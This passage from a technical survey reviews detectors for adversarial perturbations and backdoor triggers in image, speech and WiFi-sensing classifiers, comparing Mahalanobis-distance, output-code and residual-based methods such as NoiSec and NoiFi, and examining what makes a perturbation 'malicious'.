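The score measures how unusual an image is relative to the data and does not use the target model. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared only clean and adversarial images, so these figures do not show that the detector would ignore random noise of the same norm. Such noise also puts energy into low-variance directions, so it would probably raise the score too.

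On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced this to border pixels that are almost always zero in clean digits, and found that the defence was ineffective on CIFAR. A border pixel is much like the third feature in the example above, since almost any change to it is extremely unusual, whether or not it affects the label.

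### Distances in the target model's features

A later detector measures distance in the target model's own features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, recorded the activations f(x) in the layer before the output, computed their mean μ_c for each class c, and estimated one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

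min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f(x) − μ_c).

Their justification extends the two-class model. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the probabilities of the classes given an input have the form of a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. Other distributions can lead to the same softmax form, so they also tested the inference by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this was 94.1% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the softmax layer. With an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the nearest-mean rule did worse, at 63.3% against 68.7%.

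Two additions improved the score. The detector first moves the input a small step to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which requires a gradient through the target model. It also computes a distance at several layers and combines these distances using weights learned from example attacks. The results below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the closest misclassified point.

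| Attack | Mean ℓ∞ norm | AUROC, weights learned on the same attack | AUROC, weights learned on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.26 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 0.08 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

Attacks with a larger ℓ∞ norm are not necessarily easier to detect. DeepFool's perturbations had the highest mean norm but the lowest AUROC, while those of Carlini and Wagner's attack were much smaller and easier to detect. Distance in feature space therefore captures more than ℓ∞ size in the input. It measures how unusual an input is in a representation that the target model has shaped, so it also depends on what the model is sensitive to.

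The learned weights may explain part of this performance. Lee and colleagues trained them on normal, adversarial and noisy images. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) explains that noisy images are included because networks should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not flag noisy inputs as attacks. Training on these images can teach the detector which layers produce similar distances for noise and attacks, so that it gives those layers less weight, whereas the Mahalanobis distance alone does not show which layers these are.

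Researchers still use the method. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes it as a baseline, and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis score to adversarial images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on radiological images, the method was less accurate and produced more false positives than a simpler test that adds random noise to an input and checks whether the prediction changes.

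Benign changes are not always evenly spread, either. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a score based on how much the outputs of several deepfake detectors shifted, which could not distinguish attacks from ordinary JPEG compression. The paper proposes using the Mahalanobis distance in deep features instead. It hypothesizes that compression mainly disturbs the early layers, which respond to fine detail, while an attack has to disturb the deep layers that determine the label.

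### Distances in an output code

A score can also use the target model's outputs. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) changes what the network predicts so that its outputs can contradict each other. Its networks, which label every pixel of a street scene or find objects in an image, predict a string of bits instead of the standard one output per class. Each class has its own codeword, and any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits.

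With four classes, the codewords could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. If the first two classes are equally likely, the network can output the average of their codewords, (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 for each. An output of (1, 1, 1, 0) is one bit away from each of the first three codewords, and no set of class probabilities produces it. Decoding it gives 0.5 for three classes and −0.5 for the fourth. The detector finds the nearest valid probabilities, one third for each of the first three classes and zero for the last, and takes the ℓ1 norm of the difference. The score is 1 for this output and 0 for (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The detector averages this score over all pixels or objects in the image.

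The score is an ordinary ℓ1 norm, but its performance depends on the representation. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested it on a street-scene model with one output per class, which they had modified so its outputs did not have to sum to 1. The AUROC over all perturbations was 0.769, compared with 0.804 for the model with Hadamard codes. A standard score based on the uncertainty of the class probabilities reached 0.725.

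These figures count Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise as perturbations to detect, so they don't measure how well the score separates attacks from harmless changes. A refined version of the score counts the pixels whose error is unusually large given the model's confidence. Its results, from a smaller model, are more informative because they are separated by perturbation. Its AUROC was 0.959 for FGSM and 0.961 for PGD, but only 0.685 for Gaussian noise and 0.644 for salt-and-pepper noise. The low noise figures would be a weakness in a general fault detector but are an advantage in one meant to flag only attacks.

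## Detectors that show the noise to the target model

A detector that measures distances in the target model's features usually passes the whole input through the model, so the features reflect the photographed object as well as any perturbation. NoiSec, the detector behind the claim about norm and structure, subtracts a cleaned reconstruction from the input and passes only the residual through the model. This can work only if a perturbation still produces a distinctive response in the model without the image it was added to.

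### Perturbations without their images

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, had already fed perturbations to a model on their own, in order to explain attacks. They gave a network an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c, and recorded the logits for each. Logits are the numbers that enter the softmax, one per class. They then measured how closely the logits of each part, L, followed those of the sum, using the Pearson correlation:

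r = cov(L, L_c) / (σ_L · σ_{L_c}).

When a perturbation's logits correlate strongly with those of the perturbed image, the perturbation largely determines the output. To check this measure, Zhang and colleagues summed the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs from ImageNet. In 445 cases, the classifier VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlations correctly indicated which one in 96% of those cases.

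When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph, the noise had little influence, and the photograph's correlation with the sum was still 0.91. When they instead added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the perturbation correlated more strongly with the sum than the photograph did, and the photograph's correlation fell close to zero. They conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own, and that images act like noise on top of them. This also let them compute universal perturbations without the classifier's training images. With any of four other photograph collections in their place, the perturbations made GoogLeNet assign between 58.9% and 60.0% of test images to the chosen class.

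PGD perturbations computed for a single image, when shown to the classifier on their own, produced logits only weakly correlated with those of the attacked image, much as Gaussian noise did. Yet the classifier still misclassified the attacked image. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only when combined with its image.

This is a problem for NoiSec's rationale that adversarial perturbations line up with the target model's gradient. The relevant gradient is the one at the attacked image. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes with the input because different inputs activate different units. The residual alone is close to a blank image, where the gradient may point in a different direction. A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so it is more likely to have an effect on a nearly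 blank one too.

However, a detector only needs the model to respond differently to the perturbation than to benign noise, and any kind of difference is enough. The perturbation does not have to reproduce the attacked image's output by itself, which is what this correlation measures.

### From residual to score

Shahriar and colleagues built NoiSec in five steps:

1. They train a denoising autoencoder A on clean data. It receives images with added Gaussian noise and learns to return the originals.
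2. For a new input x, they compute the residual η = x − A(x).
3. They pass η through the target model as far as the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. This gives a list of features z = F(η), with 256 entries for CIFAR-10.
4. They score z by how improbable it is under a statistical model fitted to the features of benign residuals.
5. They flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

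For the fourth step, the 2024 preprint recommends a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a weighted sum of ten Gaussian distributions:

p(z) = Σ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), score = −log p(z).

Each component k has its own mean μₖ, covariance Σₖ and weight πₖ, and the weights sum to 1. With a single component, the score would be half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The mixture extends that distance to benign features that form several clusters.

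The defender needs clean examples of every class, access to the target model's internal features, and an autoencoder that the attacker cannot tamper with. The defender does not need examples of attacks.

The earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, shows what the target model contributes. Suppose its weighted sum is the only feature and the autoencoder recovers every perturbation exactly. At a budget of 8/255, the aligned perturbation gives a feature value of 96.4. Shuffled copies of it give values that average zero with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the attack lies 55 standard deviations from the benign average. In practice, the residual also contains parts of the image the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If these parts gave the benign feature a standard deviation of 50, the same attack would lie less than two standard deviations from the average.

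Shahriar and colleagues expected malicious residuals to produce larger features than benign ones, so they also tested two simple scores: the largest feature and the standard deviation of the features. Both gave only partial protection, mainly against universal perturbations and backdoor triggers. The Gaussian mixture and a score based on the distance to the five nearest benign examples worked much better on the other attacks. Size alone was therefore a weak signal even among the target model's features, and using the pattern across features helped considerably.

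They also compared the distribution of each feature separately. For most features, malicious residuals differed clearly from clean ones, while randomised noise was generally similar to clean residuals.

The two versions of the paper explain this response differently. The preprint attributes it to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The version accepted at ESORICS 2025, a computer security conference, attributes it to "non-generalizable features" and emphasises gradient alignment. The two terms are not interchangeable, because non-robust features do generalise. A network trained only on relabelled PGD attacks can classify clean photographs. The newer term fits backdoor triggers, which predict nothing in clean data, and the perturbations Nakkiran calls bugs. Gradient alignment applies to both kinds of adversarial perturbation, non-robust features and bugs, but not to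 triggers. The 2025 version explains the response to triggers by the model having memorised the pattern during training.

### The shuffled-perturbation test

To test NoiSec, Shahriar and colleagues gave each attacked image a benign counterpart by shuffling the values of its perturbation. Shuffling doesn't change the norm, so a detector that scored images by the perturbation's true norm would do no better than chance, catching about 1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

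The preprint tested 250 images per attack on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that kept the false positive rate within 1%. The target model was a ResNet34, and the black-box attacker computed perturbations on a smaller ResNet18. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, and UAP is a universal perturbation.

| Attack | ℓ2 norm, white-box | MagNet ℓ1, white-box | MagNet divergence, white-box | NoiSec, white-box | NoiSec, black-box |
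|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.28 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 96.8% | 76.4% |
| BIM | 0.28 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| PGD | 0.28 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| JSMA | 0.49 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 80.4% | 31.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 0.74 | 0.4% | 22.8% | 59.2% | 12.8% |
| UAP | 2.17 | 0.4% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 86.4% |

MagNet's ℓ1 score did no better than guessing, as the test's design implies. NoiSec's high recall on FGSM, BIM and PGD shows that perturbations computed for a single image can still produce a distinctive response without that image. This removes much of the concern raised by Zhang and colleagues' correlations, at least for these attacks.

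NoiSec did worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack, although its perturbations had more than twice the ℓ2 norm of FGSM's and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. One possible reason is that this attack adjusts the size of each perturbation to the image, so images that are easy to attack receive very small ones. Its perturbations may also depend more closely on the images they were made for, and so would lose more of their effect when the model receives them alone. The preprint doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

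In the black-box setting, NoiSec detected fewer attacks of every kind. It still detected most of the FGSM, BIM and PGD attempts, nearly all of which had failed to change the target model's label.

The 2025 version extended the test to six datasets and reported AUROC. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM, UAP and Square, which searches at random for effective patches without gradients. The table gives the average AUROC across the five attacks for each dataset.

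| Dataset | NoiSec, white-box | NoiSec, black-box | MagNet, white-box | MagNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Med-MNIST (medical images) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Speech Commands | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Activity (wireless signals) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
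| All six | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.655 | 0.612 |

MagNet had a higher AUROC than NoiSec in only one of the 60 combinations of dataset, attack and setting. NoiSec's lowest AUROC was 0.67, for black-box PGD on medical images. The gap was much smaller in a separate test of Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, where NoiSec had an AUROC of 0.92 and MagNet 0.88.

MagNet's individual results ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. They can differ from 0.5 even when norms are matched, because MagNet's divergence score depends on how a perturbation is arranged. The norm of the residual can also differ between a perturbation and its shuffled copy. An autoencoder trained to remove random noise may remove the shuffled copy almost completely but reproduce part of a smoother perturbation as if it were image content. The attack then leaves the smaller residual, so a norm-based score ranks it below the benign input. This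 could explain the 0.31, which came from the patches of the Square attack on CIFAR-10.

The test therefore rules out an explanation based on the true norm, but it doesn't show which kind of structure NoiSec detects. Shuffling breaks a perturbation's alignment with the gradient and any correlation between neighbouring pixels, and it usually changes how unusual the perturbation is under the data distribution. A detector that recognised only smooth patches could pass the test without responding to the gradient.

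A stricter control would preserve the correlations between neighbouring pixels. For example, an experimenter could use a Fourier transform to split the perturbation into waves, shift each wave by a random amount, and add them up again. This keeps the ℓ2 norm and the average correlation between pixels at any given distance, but destroys most of the alignment with the gradient. If NoiSec still separated attacks from these scrambled copies, the case for gradient alignment would be much stronger.

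### Comparing a residual with its own shuffled copies

NoiSec learns in advance what benign residuals look like, so it may raise false alarms when the noise changes. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, ASIA CCS, June 2026) addresses this with a successor, NoiFi, that uses shuffling as part of the detector itself.

NoiFi is designed for WiFi sensing, which recognises activities from how a moving body alters radio signals. A receiver estimates how much each frequency weakens as it crosses a room, and a neural network classifies the resulting table of numbers. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker alters the signal so that a gesture for turning on a light opens a door instead.

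Like NoiSec, NoiFi computes a residual η with a denoising autoencoder. It then shuffles the residual's values N times, passes the original and all the copies through the target model, and takes the average distance between the original's features and those of the copies:

α = (1/N) Σ ‖F(η) − F(η⁽ⁱ⁾)‖₂,

where η⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th shuffled copy. Shahriar and colleagues use five copies and 512 features, and set the alarm threshold from the scores of benign inputs.

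In the linear example, the aligned perturbation has a feature value of 96.4 and its shuffled copies have feature values near zero, so its NoiFi score is about 96. A benign residual in random order differs from its copies only by chance and scores about 2 on average. The detector doesn't need an advance estimate of the noise's size, because the copies contain the same entries as the residual.

The procedure resembles a permutation test. If the order of the values carries no information, the original should look like the shuffled copies. With only five copies, a benign residual would be the most extreme of the six about one time in six. A rule based on rank alone would raise too many false alarms, so NoiFi uses the size of the distance instead.

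The main evaluation used two datasets. UT-HAR covers seven human activities, recorded as tables of 90 by 500 values, and RoboFiSense covers eight movements of a robot arm, recorded as tables of 360 by 360. For each attack, Shahriar and colleagues generated 100 perturbations and used shuffled copies as the benign class. The results table gives recall at a false positive rate below 1%, with the white-box result first and the black-box second.

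| Dataset and attack | MagNet | NoiSec | NoiFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR, FGSM | 98% / 100% | 29% / 100% | 45% / 45% |
| UT-HAR, BIM | 6% / 13% | 99% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| UT-HAR, PGD | 3% / 16% | 99% / 93% | 99% / 84% |
| UT-HAR, UAP | 4% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| RoboFiSense, FGSM | 30% / 57% | 27% / 14% | 100% / 100% |
| RoboFiSense, BIM | 4% / 6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| RoboFiSense, PGD | 3% / 3% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 97% |
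| RoboFiSense, UAP | 51% / 43% | 95% / 20% | 100% / 93% |

Averaged over the eight cases, NoiFi caught 93% of white-box attacks and 89% of black-box attacks, while NoiSec caught 81% and 77%. NoiFi's relative gains are about 15%, far below the average improvements of 97% and 147% that Shahriar and colleagues state in their text. Most of NoiFi's advantage comes from three cases on RoboFiSense, where NoiSec did badly. On UT-HAR the two were close, except that NoiSec caught every black-box FGSM attack and NoiFi missed more than half.

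The FGSM results on UT-HAR also show that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a low false positive rate. In the white-box setting, MagNet, NoiSec and NoiFi had AUROCs of 0.980, 0.984 and 0.960, but their recall was 98%, 29% and 45%, respectively. A few benign inputs with unusually high scores barely affect AUROC, but they can force the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

Shahriar and colleagues attribute NoiFi's weakness here to FGSM, a single-step attack whose perturbations sometimes lack strong adversarial properties. Their other results do not fit this explanation well. White-box FGSM and UAP both succeeded 72% of the time on UT-HAR, but NoiFi caught every UAP attack. When they replaced the RoboFiSense classifier with a ResNet, the order reversed and NoiFi detected FGSM best, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.947 for PGD and 0.929 for BIM. How well NoiFi detects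 an attack seems to depend on the target model and the data as much as on the attack.

Passing a residual through the target model does not always make it easier to classify, as MagNet's success on the same attacks shows. On UT-HAR, comparing the input with its reconstruction separated FGSM from its shuffled copies almost perfectly, and NoiFi's features separated them less well.

### Benign noise that has structure

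Shuffled perturbations may be too convenient as benign examples for NoiFi. Shuffling one again produces another example of the same kind, so the benign class satisfies the detector's main assumption by design. But real noise often has structure, such as the streaks rain leaves across a camera image or the blocks left by compression.

Shahriar and colleagues tested three other kinds of benign noise, all against BIM attacks. They scaled Gaussian noise to the strength of the adversarial perturbations, made impulse noise by replacing about 1% of the values with random ones, and made burst noise by adding small patches of random intensity, for example 5 by 5 values. The table gives AUROC.

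| Benign noise | MagNet | NoiSec | NoiFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled perturbations | 0.821 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 0.774 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Impulse | 0.774 | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| Burst | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.979 |

NoiSec performed worse when the benign noise no longer resembled the Gaussian noise its statistical model was trained on. NoiFi was less affected because it builds a new comparison group for each input. Its lowest result came with burst noise, as one would expect, because shuffling scatters the patches. If the target model responds to patches, shuffling changes its features even though nobody attacked the input.

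The comparison supports NoiFi's design only for BIM, an attack that NoiFi detected perfectly under the easier conditions. The comparison also does not show how many false alarms burst noise would cause at a fixed threshold. With an AUROC of 0.979, that number could be small or quite large, depending on which benign inputs score highest.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) concerns systems in which one device computes a network's first layers and sends the results to another over a noisy channel. The channel noise makes benign inputs and attacks overlap in reconstruction error, so the detector also uses a statistical description of the residual, chosen to reflect what its designers know about the channel. This could work well where the noise is predictable, whereas NoiFi is meant for settings where it isn't.

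Shahriar and colleagues also tested NoiFi outside WiFi sensing. Its AUROC was at least 0.903 on chest X-rays and at least 0.898 on recordings of spoken commands. These results are good but weaker than most of the WiFi ones, and the benign class again consisted of shuffled perturbations.

They justify the method theoretically with the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest. Benign noise carries no information about the label, they reason, so the target model should compress it into a small region of feature space. Adversarial noise affects the label, so the model has to preserve it. But ordinary training does not enforce this principle exactly, and the claim about adversarial noise assumes that the perturbation is informative by itself. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that when a perturbation is computed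 for one image, much of the information may exist only in combination with that image.

### Imperfect residuals and small tests

An imperfect autoencoder can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. If it leaves faint outlines of real objects in a clean photograph's residual, a classifier can respond to those outlines, and shuffling destroys them. NoiFi would then give the clean photograph a high score for the same reason it gives attacks high scores. Setting the threshold on benign inputs controls these false alarms, but it also raises the score an attack must reach to be detected.

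The autoencoder may also copy part of an attack into its reconstruction, which hides that part from the detector. Training with Gaussian noise makes the autoencoder remove random-looking patterns, but it may not treat an attack as random.

Shahriar and colleagues also tried replacing the autoencoder with frequency filters, which need no training data. The filters treat the finest 2% of frequency components as noise and the rest as signal. Detection was slightly worse for FGSM and UAP on UT-HAR and remained strong on RoboFiSense. This does not solve the underlying difficulty, because any smooth part of a perturbation would be treated as signal and the detector would never examine it.

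The samples were small for claims about false positive rates of 1%. With 250 benign images, the NoiSec preprint could allow at most two false alarms per attack at that rate. A detector that flags 2 of 250 could have a true rate of about 0.1% to 2.9% (95% confidence interval). NoiFi's tests had 100 benign inputs per attack, so a rate below 1% meant no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

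Recall is also uncertain, but the most important difference is much larger than the margin of error. On FGSM, NoiFi's recall is 45%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points, while MagNet's is 98%. The difference between NoiSec's 96.8% on FGSM and 99.2% on BIM could easily be chance.

The target models were also modest. The preprint's ResNet34 classified 83.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% for the ResNet-50 used by Ilyas and colleagues. For the 2025 version, Shahriar and colleagues used target models with six to twelve layers. None of these experiments used ImageNet, whose larger, more varied photographs are probably harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct. A more accurate classifier might respond more clearly to perturbations, or more strongly to whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and the published tests do not show which.

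Computing time is less of a concern. NoiFi takes six passes through the feature layers, one for the residual and one for each of the five copies, and NoiSec takes one. The whole procedure took about 10 milliseconds per input on a graphics card released in 2018. More copies would take proportionally more time, and they did not clearly help. Detection of FGSM on UT-HAR peaked at around five copies, and the other attacks were easy to detect with any number tested.

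### Backdoor triggers

NoiSec was designed to detect both adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers. In the preprint, the trigger was a yellow 2-by-2-pixel square, and the benign images contained the same changes in shuffled positions. NoiSec caught 89.6% of triggered images at a false positive rate of at most 1%, compared with 32.4% for MagNet's divergence score and 1.2% for its ℓ1 score.

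In the 2025 version, Shahriar and colleagues switched to Gaussian noise as the benign class for backdoors, because a backdoored model also reacts to noise that resembles its trigger. A few scattered yellow pixels may produce part of the response that the complete square would. Shuffling is therefore less reliable for neutralizing triggers than for neutralizing adversarial perturbations, whose effect depends on thousands of small changes being in the right places.

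The change makes the test less informative about norm and structure. The yellow square had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.83, concentrated in 12 values, so at least one of those values must change by more than 0.8. Gaussian noise with the same ℓ2 norm, spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by about 0.05, and rarely by more than 0.25. An ℓ∞ threshold of 0.5 on the true perturbation would separate the square from the noise without using the target model.

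With Gaussian noise as the benign class, NoiSec's AUROC was 0.98 for the square trigger, 0.95 for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and 0.88 for an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned training images correct. Two specialised backdoor detectors, which check how stable a prediction is when the defender scales the input or the model's parameters, did somewhat worse on average, though one reached 0.99 on WaNet. NoiSec is competitive as a backdoor detector, but these results are weak evidence on whether it works by recognising structure.

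*SCR* (2026), a method for finding backdoor-poisoned samples, avoids showing the model a residual at all. It first passes the complete sample through an encoder, then estimates what the features would have been without poisoning, using clean samples of the same class. The difference between the two is a residual in feature space:

rᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢᶜᶠ,

where hᵢ is the sample's actual features and hᵢᶜᶠ is the estimate. A large residual may simply reflect an unusual but harmless sample, so *SCR* looks for a shift in the same direction across many samples. This suits backdoors, because one trigger tends to move every poisoned sample in a similar way. It would be less suitable for attacks computed separately for each image, which need not share a direction, and it requires a collection of suspect samples where NoiSec and NoiFi can judge a single input.

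## What makes a perturbation malicious

The tests of NoiSec and NoiFi sort inputs into benign and malicious ones, but "malicious" can refer to three different facts about a perturbation.

- By effect, a perturbation is malicious if it makes the model err.
- By origin, it is malicious if someone computed it to make a model err.
- By intent, it is malicious if the person who made or sent it wants to cause harm.

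Definitions in the literature often combine origin, intent and effect. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, quote a widely accepted definition of an adversarial example as an input "intentionally designed by an attacker to fool the model". This wording concerns origin and perhaps intent, and would include a failed attempt. Their formal version also requires the model's answer to differ from the true label, which adds effect.

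### Failed attacks as a detection target

For NoiFi, Shahriar and colleagues define benign noise as unintentional distortion, and a benign input as one whose noise does not affect the prediction. They define adversarial noise as noise crafted to degrade the model's performance or cause a misclassification. These definitions give no clear answer when the origin of the noise doesn't match its effect. Accidental noise that changes the predicted label is neither benign nor adversarial. A crafted perturbation that fails is adversarial in origin, but like benign noise, it does not change the prediction.

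In the NoiFi experiments, a perturbation counts as malicious if it came from an attack, even if the attack failed. NoiFi's perfect recall on white-box universal perturbations in UT-HAR includes the 28 of 100 that did not change the predicted label. If "malicious" meant that the model erred, those 28 detections would be false alarms.

NoiSec's black-box results depend even more on this choice. In the 2024 preprint, transferred FGSM perturbations lowered the target's accuracy only from 83.3% to 81.3%. If perturbations are judged by their effect on the target, nearly all of NoiSec's detections of them would be false alarms.

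Shahriar and colleagues argue that an attack works only when the perturbation, the input and the target model fit together. This fit can fail when an attacker starts with very small perturbations to explore the system, computes them on a substitute model, or loses part of the pattern when a sensor re-encodes the signal. Catching these failed attempts gives the defender time to respond before an attack does damage.

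This goal makes sense for an operator who can investigate alarms. It is less attractive if an alarm only withholds the model's answer, because that answer would usually have been right. Chen and colleagues' penalty for rejecting slightly perturbed inputs accounts for this loss of correct answers.

### From structure to malice

Shahriar and colleagues sometimes go further and describe structure as evidence of intent. They write that distorting the structure of adversarial noise ends up "revealing its malicious intent". Getting from structure to intent takes four premises, which they do not set out separately:

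1. Perturbations computed to mislead a model fit that model's sensitivities, either by lining up with its gradient or by matching a trigger it has memorised.
2. A perturbation that fits the model's sensitivities makes the model err.
3. Changes that nobody computed for this purpose do not fit them.
4. Anyone who computes such a perturbation wants to cause harm.

The cases below pull the three readings apart.

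| Case | Model errs | Computed to cause an error | Harm intended | Fits the model's sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful gradient attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transferred attack that fails | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Compression that changes the label | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random noise that happens to change the label | Yes | No | No | Slightly |
| Researcher's test of a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
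| Shuffled perturbation sent by an attacker | Usually no | No | Yes | No |

The premise that computed perturbations fit the model holds well for white-box gradient attacks. It is weaker for transferred attacks, which fit perturbations to a substitute model. These perturbations fit the target only to the extent that the two models are sensitive to the same changes.

Aligning a perturbation with the model's sensitivities does not guarantee an error either. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, a perfectly aligned perturbation of 0.002 per value moves the score by about 6. An image with a score of 10 keeps its label, although the perturbation has the same structure as a successful attack.

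A detector depends most on the claim that innocent changes lack this structure, but compression is a clear counterexample. JPEG files scored like attacks in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. In a control experiment to measure this resemblance, the study altered twenty real images in ordinary ways and compared the resulting shifts in its deepfake detectors' outputs with those from suspected attacks.

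| Ordinary change | Cosine similarity to suspected attacks |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.890 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Poisson noise | 0.642 |

On a test set of 24,404 images, real photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs almost always caused a false alarm. A test with only the stronger Gaussian noise would have missed the problem. *Provable Adversarial Detection* argues that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, citing an AUROC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise. That result supports the claim well for random noise but only weakly for compression.

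Compression can also change a model's answer. *Stay-Positive* (2025) finds that networks trained to separate real photographs from generated ones can learn to treat the artefacts of WEBP, a common image format, as a sign of a real photograph. Adding WEBP compression to a generated image then weakens the evidence that it is fake. Someone who saves a generated image as WEBP to make the file smaller could cause an error without computing a perturbation or knowing that a classifier exists.

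Watermarks and sensor patterns can act in the same way. Suppose most of a classifier's training photographs of yachts came from one agency and carried its watermark. The classifier might learn to associate the mark with yachts and label a watermarked picture of a harbour wall "yacht". The mark would then work like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody planted it for that purpose. A fixed pattern of faulty pixels in one camera could have the same effect if that camera took most of the training photographs in one class.

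Random noise can also cause errors when it happens to align with a direction the model is sensitive to. Such noise is malicious only in its effect. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors in a linear model in 1% of draws. Those draws have a cosine of at least about 0.04 with the sensitive direction, which is more than twice the typical 0.018 but far below the 1 of a computed attack.

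The last premise, which infers intent from origin, fails when someone attacks a model for a good reason. A researcher measuring a classifier's robustness with PGD computes the same perturbation as a criminal using the same software, image and settings. An anomaly score depends only on the input and the detector, so even an improved score would be the same for both.

Some people use adversarial perturbations for protection. Shahriar and colleagues mention a defence by Shankar and Chakraborty in which a WiFi transmitter adds small perturbations to its own signals, so that an eavesdropper's model misclassifies what people in the room are doing. Judged by effect and origin, these perturbations are malicious towards the eavesdropper's model, but their purpose is to protect the people in the room.

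In the opposite case, an attacker sends a shuffled perturbation, perhaps because of a bug in their software or to find out what the detector lets through. In the tests of NoiSec and NoiFi, the same input would be a benign example, and passing it would count as correct.

Structure can still be evidence of an attack, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common harmless structure is. Where attacks are rare and low-quality JPEGs are common, the JPEGs could cause most of a detector's alarms. If the same detector received only uncompressed images from a single camera, those false alarms would disappear, and any remaining alarm would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

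A high structure-based score is evidence that an input fits the target model's sensitivities, but it does not show who made the input or why. An operator needs evidence from outside the input for that, such as access logs, a series of nearly identical queries from one account, or a digital signature that the camera attached to the original image.

### Large changes without separable noise

Some attacks rotate an image slightly, recolour part of it or generate a new picture instead of adding faint noise. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two slightly rotated and shifted 32 × 32 images that misled a classifier, although a person would hardly notice the change. Each image differed from its original in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values. The ℓ2 norm of each change was at least 15.83, about nine times the norm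 of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

At that norm, a change needs very little alignment with the gradient to move the score. In the linear example, moving the score by 10 with a norm of 15.83 takes a cosine of only 0.011, less than the 0.018 typical of a random direction. Random noise of the same norm would lower the score by at least 10 in about a quarter of draws. The rotation is useful to an attacker because people accept the rotated image as normal, whereas noise of that size would be obvious.

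A detector that examines residuals may find little of use in either their size or their pattern. For example, an autoencoder trained on photographs of dogs at various angles should reconstruct a slightly rotated dog with the rotation intact, so the residual x − A(x) is small even though the true perturbation δ is large. Whether this happens depends on the training images and the kind of change. NoiSec detected WaNet's slightly warped images, but that test included no benign warping for comparison.

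Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition of such attacks, which researchers call unrestricted. The attacker applies a transformation that no ℓp norm on the pixels limits, to an image that the model classifies correctly. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People still give the image its original label.
- The model gives it a different label.
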